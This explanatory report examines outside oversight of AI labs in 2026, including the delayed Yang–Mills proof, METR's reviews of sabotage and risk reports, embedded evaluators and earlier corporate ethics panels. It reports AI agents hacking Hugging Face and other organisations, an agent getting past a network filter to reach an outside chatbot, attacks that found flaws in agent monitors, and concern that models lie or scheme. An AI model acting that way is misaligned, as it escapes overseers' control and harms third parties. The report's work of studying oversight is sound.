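Outside reviewers were able to delay the release of OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof. The Clay Institute's prize problem asks for a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists as rigorous mathematics and has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI claimed to have proved only the existence part. It gave its 1,147-page proof to a Shepherding Committee of five physicists, who said publicly that they "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it. David Gross, a Nobel laureate, chaired the committee, and the other members were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov.

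Two outside panels disagreed about the decision. According to *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, AGMAI called for the immediate release of the details. It could not require this, and the physicists withheld the proof.

The reviewers released the Lean code with an assessment in November and gave a fuller account on 25 November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the model had constructed Yang–Mills theory. The reviewers wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. On this evidence, they recommend holding a proof back for a short, fixed period so that readers receive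 it with an account of what it does and does not establish.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is an example in their favor. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge reported in October that the Lean code does not match the argument in OpenAI's paper. Hansen expects the code to be a sound solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But mathematicians had spent a month trying to understand the result from a paper that differs from the verified proof, and a brief comparison of the two could have warned them.

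The Yang–Mills delay was seriously flawed because OpenAI had already announced the result. The Columbia blog's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* argues that a month of secrecy protected misleading claims from anyone able to challenge them. OpenAI had advertised a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particles and forces, but the post points out that the construction contains no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs. An earlier post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, says that the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence proof that OpenAI produced. Jaffe wrote that description with Edward Witten, who sits on AGMAI, so both panels had a member who knew what the problem required.

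A reader of the blog fairly compared the arrangement to a repository that posts the titles and abstracts of extraordinary papers but withholds the papers themselves. If the announcement had been held back along with the proof, the physicists would still have had their time, and the company would not have had a month of unchallenged publicity.

On 25 November, 30 days after the announcement, the committee released all the material it still had and marked each item as unassessed. Its members still thought that a check before release was valuable, but concluded that the group applying a delay should not also set the policy. They wanted physicists to decide the policy in an open discussion, preferably under a professional society, and promised not to delay any release until then.

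This power also depended on OpenAI's consent. The company had its own copy of the proof and, as far as is publicly known, could have posted it on any of those 30 days. The physicists had no control over the research itself, so OpenAI could set its model to work on the next problem while they were still reading.

### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has firmer authority. In September 2024 the company announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, with the power to delay a model's release until it was satisfied about safety. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel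 of Sony.

The committee gained some protection when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Under commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it stayed with the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, and it can require safeguards or stop a release. Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, though he may attend the company board's meetings as an observer. When the Associated Press asked him whether the committee had ever held up a release, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee has never needed this power or has been reluctant to use it.

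The committee would probably have had little to do in the case of the 4,000 problems. Its clearest power concerns releasing models, and OpenAI ran the problems on an unreleased model. The committee might object if the work itself were dangerous, for example because the agents could escape onto the internet, but a doctoral student losing a topic is not a safety risk in that sense. The committee's members are also directors, which makes them independent of the managers but not outsiders like AGMAI's members.

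Anthropic gave the last power in the table to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose design it set out in September 2023. The trustees hold a special class of shares that pays them nothing but lets them elect and remove some of the directors. The number they can elect is due to grow to a majority of the board within four years. Trustees must have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they choose their own successors. The first five were Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures. Matheny and Christiano have since left.

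The trustees have used their power to choose directors, appointing Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Neither appointment shows whether a board they dominate would stop a profitable project. The trustees cannot cancel a training run themselves, and a sufficiently large majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard in case the design failed, but it also means the trustees are weakest when nearly all the investors disagree with them.

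### The panel that would verify a claim of AGI

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest corporate partner, agreed that if OpenAI declared it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a panel of independent experts would have to verify the claim. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The announcement did not name the experts.

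OpenAI was to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Both companies needed a third party to decide, because OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it.

The experts could have refused to confirm the claim, but they could not have slowed the work that led to it. Even so, the agreement counters a common objection to outside panels, since two companies with a great deal at stake agreed to accept outsiders' judgement on a difficult technical question. They did so because each needed protection from the other, and mathematicians have no comparable contract with OpenAI.

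### The pauses of July to September 2026

Both companies stopped some work in 2026, for reasons unrelated to mathematics. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for deployment. The company said in its September post *Path to Astra* that it had kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

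Anthropic also disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August it reported in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run and announced that it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer, so outsiders were unsure which incident had prompted it.

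Public accounts describe all of these as the companies' own decisions, and there is no sign that an outside body ordered one or had to approve the restart. OpenAI's safety committee may have been involved privately. Outsiders supplied some of the evidence. Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI knew who was responsible, and the research organisation METR published an investigation of the agents' behaviour on 26 August. By then OpenAI had announced its two-week pause, and it restarted the large run two days later. The companies have since promised to let outside evaluators work on their premises, which would improve the evidence but give no one a veto.

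Altman accepts that a company should sometimes slow down, and argues in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. Six days after that interview appeared, OpenAI excluded the pace of its mathematics from AGMAI's remit. OpenAI seems not to count harm to a profession as a safety problem, which would make the two positions consistent.

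The summer's incidents may have delayed the mathematics anyway. OpenAI wrote in its AGMAI announcement that on 28 August it began training the model that solved Navier–Stokes. The hold on its largest run ended the same day, so this may have been the run on hold. If so, a break-in at Hugging Face delayed OpenAI's theorem-proving by some weeks, longer than any mathematician is known to have delayed it.

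The September pause seems to have had less effect. OpenAI finished its Yang–Mills formalization on 16 October, about three weeks after announcing the pause. A model that formalizes a proof normally runs Lean repeatedly to test its code, which is a form of tool use. OpenAI may have used a less capable model, made an exception, or lifted the pause by then. An outside body with a right to be told would at least know which of these happened.

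### Should outsiders have a veto?

The best argument for a veto is that the people who decide on the research are not the people it harms. A student who loses three years of work has no vote at OpenAI, while the managers who approve the run gain publicity from it and may find it hard to wait when a competitor is close. In the Navier–Stokes case, a panel that could impose a two-week wait on any run prompted by a rumour about other people's work would have given Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge time to publish first, and might have prevented most of the dispute over credit.

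A company's directors should be able to give an advisory board a narrow veto over certain experiments, since companies routinely give investors and lenders a veto over mergers or new debt. The company could object that its directors have a legal duty to run it and may not hand that duty to outsiders. But OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, and their directors have considerable freedom because they must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose. The contract granting the veto would need careful drafting to respect the directors' legal duty.

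A panel would slow research mainly if it had to approve every run. Nine people in several time zones cannot examine each experiment at a company that runs thousands. Letting a run go ahead unless the panel objects within ten days would avoid most of the delay. The company could still stop a dangerous run immediately, without waiting for the panel.

The objection about expertise is harder to answer. Mathematicians can judge what a solved problem would do to their field, but they are not qualified to decide whether a training run is secure. Even in mathematics, a panel of nine would not know who is working on each of 4,000 problems. Panel members would also have their own interests, and someone who has spent ten years on a conjecture should not be able to forbid a machine to try it. The physicists' proposal to separate the people who write a rule from those who apply it would help, because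 the panel could then block only the kinds of run that the profession had agreed on beforehand.

The strongest objection to a veto is that competitors would continue the research. While OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof was still secret, Alpöge and Ethan Sussman were posting their own AI-assisted work on the subject, and they also claimed a proof in four dimensions. A veto at OpenAI would not have stopped them. The student whose topic vanished would still have lost it to somebody else, perhaps a few weeks later. Only a rule that binds every large laboratory could prevent this, and a panel invited by one company cannot make such a rule. A veto at a single company would still be effective against harms that the company causes by itself, such as rushing to overtake a researcher who has confided in its staff.

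On balance, outsiders have a weak case for a general veto over mathematical research and a much better one for a short delay. A learned society could write the rule, and a panel could apply it with published reasons and a fixed end date. A two-week delay would do OpenAI little harm on a problem that has been open for 90 years. It would give a researcher time to post an almost finished paper and the panel time to ask why the company had chosen that problem, though it would not protect the topic for long. For this to work, OpenAI would have to tell the panel about a run before it starts, which it has not promised AGMAI it will do.

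## Outside review of laboratories' safety findings

AI companies already show some outsiders a good deal about their internal models when the subject is safety rather than mathematics. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, has the fullest public record of these outsiders. It has reviewed a test method for OpenAI and several risk reports for Anthropic, and in 2026 both companies let its staff work on their premises. METR usually publishes its terms with its findings, so readers can compare what it asked for with what the companies did.

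### Why "low risk" is harder to check than a theorem

Nobody can verify a claim that a model poses low risk by rerunning a computer check, as outsiders could with the Riemann proof. The claim is a judgement about future harm, based on test results, internal records and conversations with staff. Most of this evidence is confidential, so readers have to trust the reviewers. The reviewers often have to trust the company, because it chooses which parts of the evidence they see.

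Even with complete evidence, two competent reviewers could disagree about whether to call a risk low. Suppose a company gives its model 1,000 test tasks and the model never tries to sabotage any of them. With 95% confidence, this rules out a sabotage rate above about 0.3%, because at that rate the model would complete 1,000 tasks without sabotage only one time in twenty. If the company's staff then give the model a million real tasks, a rate just below the limit would still mean almost 3,000 acts of sabotage. The calculation also holds only if the model behaves the same way in real tasks as in tests, which may be false if it can recognise a test.

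Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that outside evaluators often have limited access to models, limited information and little time, which makes their work less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to provide "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

Some safety findings are closer to proofs. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October, also revealed new ones. A successful attack shows that the monitor has a flaw, and the company can repeat the attack to confirm it, whereas readers would have learned much less from three weeks without a successful attack.

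### Seventeen recommendations for gpt-oss

OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 as open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. A company cannot recall such a model if somebody retrains it to help with an attack. OpenAI therefore retrained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, before the release to see how dangerous it could become in biology, chemistry and hacking. It compared the results with the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities.

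METR (2025) reviewed the method under a narrow brief. OpenAI accepted suggestions for extra tests or better ways to draw out dangerous capabilities, but only if they concerned catastrophic risk and its staff could carry them out within 14 working days. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Carried out, by METR's count |
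|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's capabilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI put the total at nine. METR classed one urgent request as only partly addressed, which may explain the difference. Uptake was therefore about half overall, but five out of six for the urgent requests.

The most valuable change probably concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten the expert level on the other three biology tests, so a misleading ProtocolQA score could have decided whether a model counted as High. METR asked for extra checks on the test. OpenAI fixed problems that had inflated models' scores and retested all the models. It also retrained gpt-oss on laboratory procedures containing deliberate mistakes, which made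 the attempt to draw out dangerous skills more realistic.

OpenAI told METR why it had declined the other recommendations. METR's summary does not detail these reasons, but it describes one disagreement closely. METR had asked what results would make a model count as High. OpenAI answered that it decides through a "holistic process" covering test results, threats and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. Without the thresholds, an outsider who knows a model's score cannot tell whether it should alarm OpenAI.

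A nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing. OpenAI had METR remove a passage comparing the published research paper with an earlier draft, because the company considers its drafts confidential. METR says the removal did not change its conclusions, but the comparison might have shown readers how OpenAI had responded to the question about thresholds. The review improved the evidence and added information to the paper. METR's brief excluded the decision to release the model, and there is no public sign that the review affected that decision.

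### Anthropic's sabotage reports

Anthropic asked METR to review a written argument as well as the tests behind it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models might act against people's wishes in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and concluded that this risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report in October 2025 with reviews by one of its own teams and by METR.

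Anthropic (2025) described the exercise as a trial of "a potential future accountability process". It had decided that Claude Opus 4, the main model concerned, was not capable enough to require such a report. A negative review would have embarrassed the company but would have had no consequences under its policy.

METR saw drafts of Anthropic's report with and without the redactions, received other unpublished material and interviewed staff. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that this let METR judge whether Anthropic was hiding anything important. METR found the redactions justified on balance. Both the report and the review changed as the two sides exchanged comments, so the review affected at least the text. The public cannot compare the drafts, and Anthropic's published conclusion remained that the risk was "very low".

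METR reviewed two versions of the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. The first was dated 11 February 2026. The second, which METR received on 3 March, contained changes that METR expected Anthropic to make in the public report too. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, calls the evidence "generally clearly represented" but says that more analysis would help in places. METR had used the same words about the February version, so the revision had not changed its view on that point. METR's comments were probably one reason for the revision, though the order of events does not prove it.

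METR also tried writing the risk assessment itself, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had more access and more editorial freedom than in its earlier work with companies, and it could consider dangers beyond those in a company's own report, although it still needed all four companies to agree. The report concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which a model runs outside its developer's control, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. There is no public sign that any of the companies changed a decision because of the report.

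### External review in Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic made outside review part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous models, in version 3.0 (February 2026). The policy now requires regular Risk Reports, and its section on external review covers the choice of reviewers, when they see the report, what access they get and what their reviews should contain. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomed the reports but noted that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

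In April, Anthropic gave the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers the company chooses. This makes it harder for the company to pick a friendly reviewer. But the trustees cannot choose a reviewer themselves, and they had not requested a review when the August Risk Report came out, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

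METR criticised the February Risk Report much more sharply than the sabotage reports. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Even with access to unpublished material, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) gives two of its reasons. Anthropic had used a survey, although METR's research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research considerably before fully automating it.

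METR's updated review already accounted for the changes METR expected Anthropic to make, so METR did not think those changes solved the problem. METR (2026) nevertheless recommends its original review, which covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it. That seems sensible, since a review of promised changes is hard to use until the public can read them. METR's criticism probably affected the wording, but METR could not make Anthropic withdraw a conclusion that METR considered poorly supported.

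Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models pose in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR's earlier criticism may have contributed, but Anthropic also had newer models and six more months of evidence to consider.

METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October and its review of the section on automated research on 5 November, almost ten and twelve weeks after the report came out in August. Anthropic may have received comments privately before then, but other readers had to wait for the published reviews, and a company can train and release a model in less time.

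### The redacted findings on Anthropic's pace

METR's findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, also published on 5 November, attracted much more attention. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to the research.

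Anthropic gave METR unpublished benchmark scores and interviews with its researchers. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that METR was completely free to form its own conclusions and that many of them matched his. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also admitted that Anthropic "redacted a lot", which makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining what drove the acceleration would help competitors go faster and increase the danger. His argument is reasonable, but the redactions mean that the public has METR's conclusion without some of the findings that most influenced it.

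Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed a "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic applies that policy itself, so her opinion has no formal effect. McCandlish replied to METR's findings by promising a report in the coming weeks on how Anthropic measured up to the policy, along with new safety and security measures. It is too early to say whether the review influenced those measures.

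### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI also brought in outside investigators after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated jointly. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

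The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. Six closely resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added one about whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate, though a regulator would probably have asked about these first.

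OpenAI invited the outside reviewers for two days at the end of July. When they pointed out gaps in their data, it invited them back for two more days, and then for another two in mid-August. They worked with about 285 records of individual agents on the first visits, and OpenAI supplied a set of 1,196 for the last one. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not retrieve data from the company's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.

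METR took no payment but accepted computing credits worth about $400,000. The investigators needed the credits because the records were far too long for them to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, for much of the analysis. They warned that it made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was describing, and might conceivably have lied. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* commented on the forum LessWrong that this method was "laughably unacceptable" if models really do scheme together. The objection is serious, although the investigators had little alternative because they had only six days.

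OpenAI and the investigators agreed at the outset that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public report except a general description of the work's scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The investigators stated on the first page that, apart from redactions they noted, nothing important to their conclusions was missing. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented.

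Wijk and colleagues admitted that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry had affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions. The admission is to their credit, and it shows why refusing a fee does not make a reviewer fully independent. METR depends on companies for access, and a company that dislikes one report can decline to cooperate on the next.

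The investigators' complaints about missing data improved the evidence, and OpenAI drew on their work in its report. The investigators did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it. The public record does not show whether their private drafts influenced any of OpenAI's decisions, including the August pause in some of its training.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September, Amodei promised a more lasting arrangement, in which Anthropic would embed outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Altman promised to match it. An embedded evaluator could notice a problem that nobody had thought to include in an agreed list of questions.

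The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic now lists economic and operational independence among its conditions for evaluators, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Accenture does not seem to meet the independence condition, given its existing business with Anthropic.

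In mid-October Anthropic announced that six employees of the outside evaluator METR had company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories, but METR may say publicly that it considers a redaction unjustified. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over publication, and a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open.

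Anthropic gives outside evaluators one of three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators answer narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report on these terms. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. As of October, only METR had the highest level.

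Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. The comparison holds for access, but a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave. McCandlish said that the November findings on Anthropic's pace came from a separate project, so they do not show what the embedded staff can achieve. As far as public reports show, the six had not changed a Risk Report or a decision by early December.

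### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September. Depending on the task, the assessors will see some of what OpenAI's researchers use, including unreleased models, source code and training data.

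Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, setting its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to technical assistance than to an audit.

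thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four choices but concludes that the agreements do not fulfil Altman's promise. The assessors have no access to the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual assessors and selects the staff they may speak to.

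The rules on interviews are especially restrictive. If an engineer told Apollo that her team had ignored a warning, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it some other way. Apollo may say that OpenAI refused to confirm a claim, and OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. These protections are useful, but they don't help if the engineer is afraid to speak.

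In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said that working with independent safety organisations remained central to its safety work. Balesni says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to speak.

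The agreements are too recent to have changed much. Even if Transluce began its six-week assessment on the day of signing, it would finish on 28 December, and Apollo's four months would run until mid-March. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. OpenAI plans to provide information for that assessment on how it uses test results when deciding whether to release a model, the subject it excluded from METR's 2025 review of gpt-oss.

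## What became of earlier company panels

Technology companies had been inviting outsiders to oversee them for years before OpenAI signed its agreements with four assessors, and some of those panels no longer exist. The five in the table judged products and business conduct, not research results. Their record therefore offers some evidence about whether companies listen to outsiders, but very little about whether outsiders can judge a proof.

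| Panel | Remit | Access | Main advice | What the company did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers, 2016–2018 | Anything the health unit did | Everything except patient data; own budget; no secrecy agreement | Publish hospital contracts, involve the public, make promises binding on future owners | Carried out much of the 2017 advice; gave a vague answer about its parent company in 2018 | Closed when the unit moved to Google |
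| Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, 2019 | Ethical questions about AI | No time to use any | None published | Chose the members, then gave up on the council | Google dissolved it after nine days |
| Axon's AI Ethics Board, up to the 2022 resignations | Ethics of policing technology | Axon promised to consult it | No face recognition on body cameras; no trial of Taser drones | Accepted the advice on face recognition; announced the drones anyway, then paused them | Nine members resigned |
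| OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, from 2025 | Effects of ChatGPT and Sora on users' emotions and mental health | OpenAI had already consulted many members informally | Reported unanimous warning against an adult mode | Kept working on it, then postponed it indefinitely | No end reported |
| Meta's Oversight Board, from 2020 | Decisions about posts, and the rules behind them | Cases that users appeal or Meta refers | More than 300 recommendations | Must obey rulings on posts; may reject recommendations | Still at work |

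### DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers

DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, founded its health unit in February 2016. The company had already been working for seven months with the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, on Streams, a phone app that alerts doctors and nurses to acute kidney injury. People were likely to worry about a sister company of Google handling patient records, so DeepMind announced a panel of nine outsiders when it announced the unit.

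Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, picked the members of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel himself, and wrote in its first report (2017) that he wanted people who "could be angry and critical". This method of selection invites the most suspicion, but he gave the members a great deal of freedom. They signed a short pledge instead of a nondisclosure agreement, elected their own chair, set their own agenda and could speak to the press at any time. They also published a register of their interests. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year, which they could spend on experts without its approval, and covered the difference when they spent £59,315. Their only obligation was to publish an annual report, and the company had no say in its contents.

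Julian Huppert, the former member of parliament who chaired the panel, writes in *A New model for oversight of technology companies* that the panel used the money to have a security firm inspect everything from the app's code to the data centre. It published the firm's findings in full, including a handful of minor failings. Huppert asked Microsoft's health business whether it would allow the same, and it replied that it had no need to, because it knew its product was secure. The panel also hired lawyers to judge whether DeepMind's agreement with the Royal Free was legal. Huppert doubts that DeepMind knew who the lawyers were until afterwards.

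The lawyers concluded that DeepMind had not broken the law. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act when it supplied 1.6 million patients' details for testing the app. Despite the panel's access, Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* said its members did not seem entirely sure how the company applied AI to medical records. Streams used no AI at the time, which may explain some of the confusion.

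The company's public reply, DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017), quotes 15 recommendations and answers them by subject. DeepMind promised to fix every security weakness, pay the reviewers a modest fee and publish all its future contracts with the National Health Service (NHS). It had already published three such contracts, so the last promise mainly committed it to continuing an existing practice. The panel also wanted DeepMind to study how Streams might affect lawsuits and staff monitoring. DeepMind conceded little on this, arguing that existing hospital software already recorded the time of people's actions.

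DeepMind wrote in its reply that it had met many of the medical Royal Colleges, the professional bodies for British doctors, in response to earlier comments from the reviewers. This is unusually direct evidence of the panel's influence, because companies rarely name a panel as the reason for something they did. DeepMind had a motive to flatter its own panel, but it could easily have announced the meetings without mentioning the reviewers.

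A year later, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) revisited its advice. It found that the company had put two new hospital contracts on its website, and that work with the public had changed the most. DeepMind now had a group of more than 50 patients and carers to consult, and had held a day-long meeting to agree on its values. The panel considered the security problems resolved, although several of the fixes DeepMind listed were still only planned. The panel probably deserves some credit for the public engagement, since it had criticised the lack of it the year before. The regulator probably does too, since its investigation had led DeepMind to admit that it should have involved patients much earlier.

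Each reviewer could receive a fee of £6,157 a year, the standard rate for a non-executive director in the NHS, or about £55,000 for all nine. Under new terms that came with the fee, the head of DeepMind's applied AI division would have the final decision on new members, and the company asked for five working days' notice before the panel published anything outside its annual report. The panel agreed to all of this. The terms did not silence the reviewers, but they gave the company formal power over the panel's membership.

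### The promise that Alphabet could undo

In the 2018 report, the reviewers also asked what would happen if Alphabet, the parent company of both DeepMind and Google, told the health unit to do something it had promised not to do. They recommended that DeepMind specify which data could ever pass to other parts of Alphabet. They also wanted it to find ways to make its voluntary promises survive a new chief executive or a decision by its owners.

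The unit's head, Dominic King, replied in June with *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018). He pointed to the contracts that left hospitals in control of their data and said that a business model would come later. He did not explain how promises outside the contracts would bind Alphabet.

*Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced on 13 November that DeepMind's Streams team would join Google. It assured hospitals that control of patient data would not change, but did not mention the review panel. Research Professional News reported that the move would also end the panel. DeepMind explained that the panel concentrated on Britain and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business (Silicon UK, *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*).

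That was a fair reason to redesign the panel but a weak reason to have none. Huppert writes that neither of the teams that inherited the work adopted anything equivalent. According to Medical Device Network, Google also announced no plans to publish its NHS contracts as DeepMind had done. DeepMind had accepted the recommendation to publish contracts more plainly than almost any other, but Google apparently did not feel bound by it.

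The reviewers' freedom to speak may have kept them from learning in advance of the plan to move the unit to Google. Huppert explains that because they had signed no secrecy agreement, DeepMind could tell them about its own affairs but not about matters at Alphabet that required one. The plan very likely did. Members bound to secrecy might have heard of it in time to object, though only in private.

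Huppert calls the experiment "a mixed bag". He is sure it improved how DeepMind Health worked, and thinks some of the improvements outlived the panel. But he does not think it showed the public that the company deserved trust. Journalists were used to sanitised company reports, so they treated each criticism as a hint of something worse, and two and a half years was too little time to change that.

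### Google's nine-day council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. The company's president of global affairs presented it as an addition to the internal procedures for applying Google's AI Principles, an ethical charter from June 2018 (Walker, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*). Google asked eight people to advise it on subjects such as face recognition and bias in algorithms. Reuters' *Google to pull plug on AI ethics council* (2019) reports that the council's recommendations were also meant for researchers and other companies.

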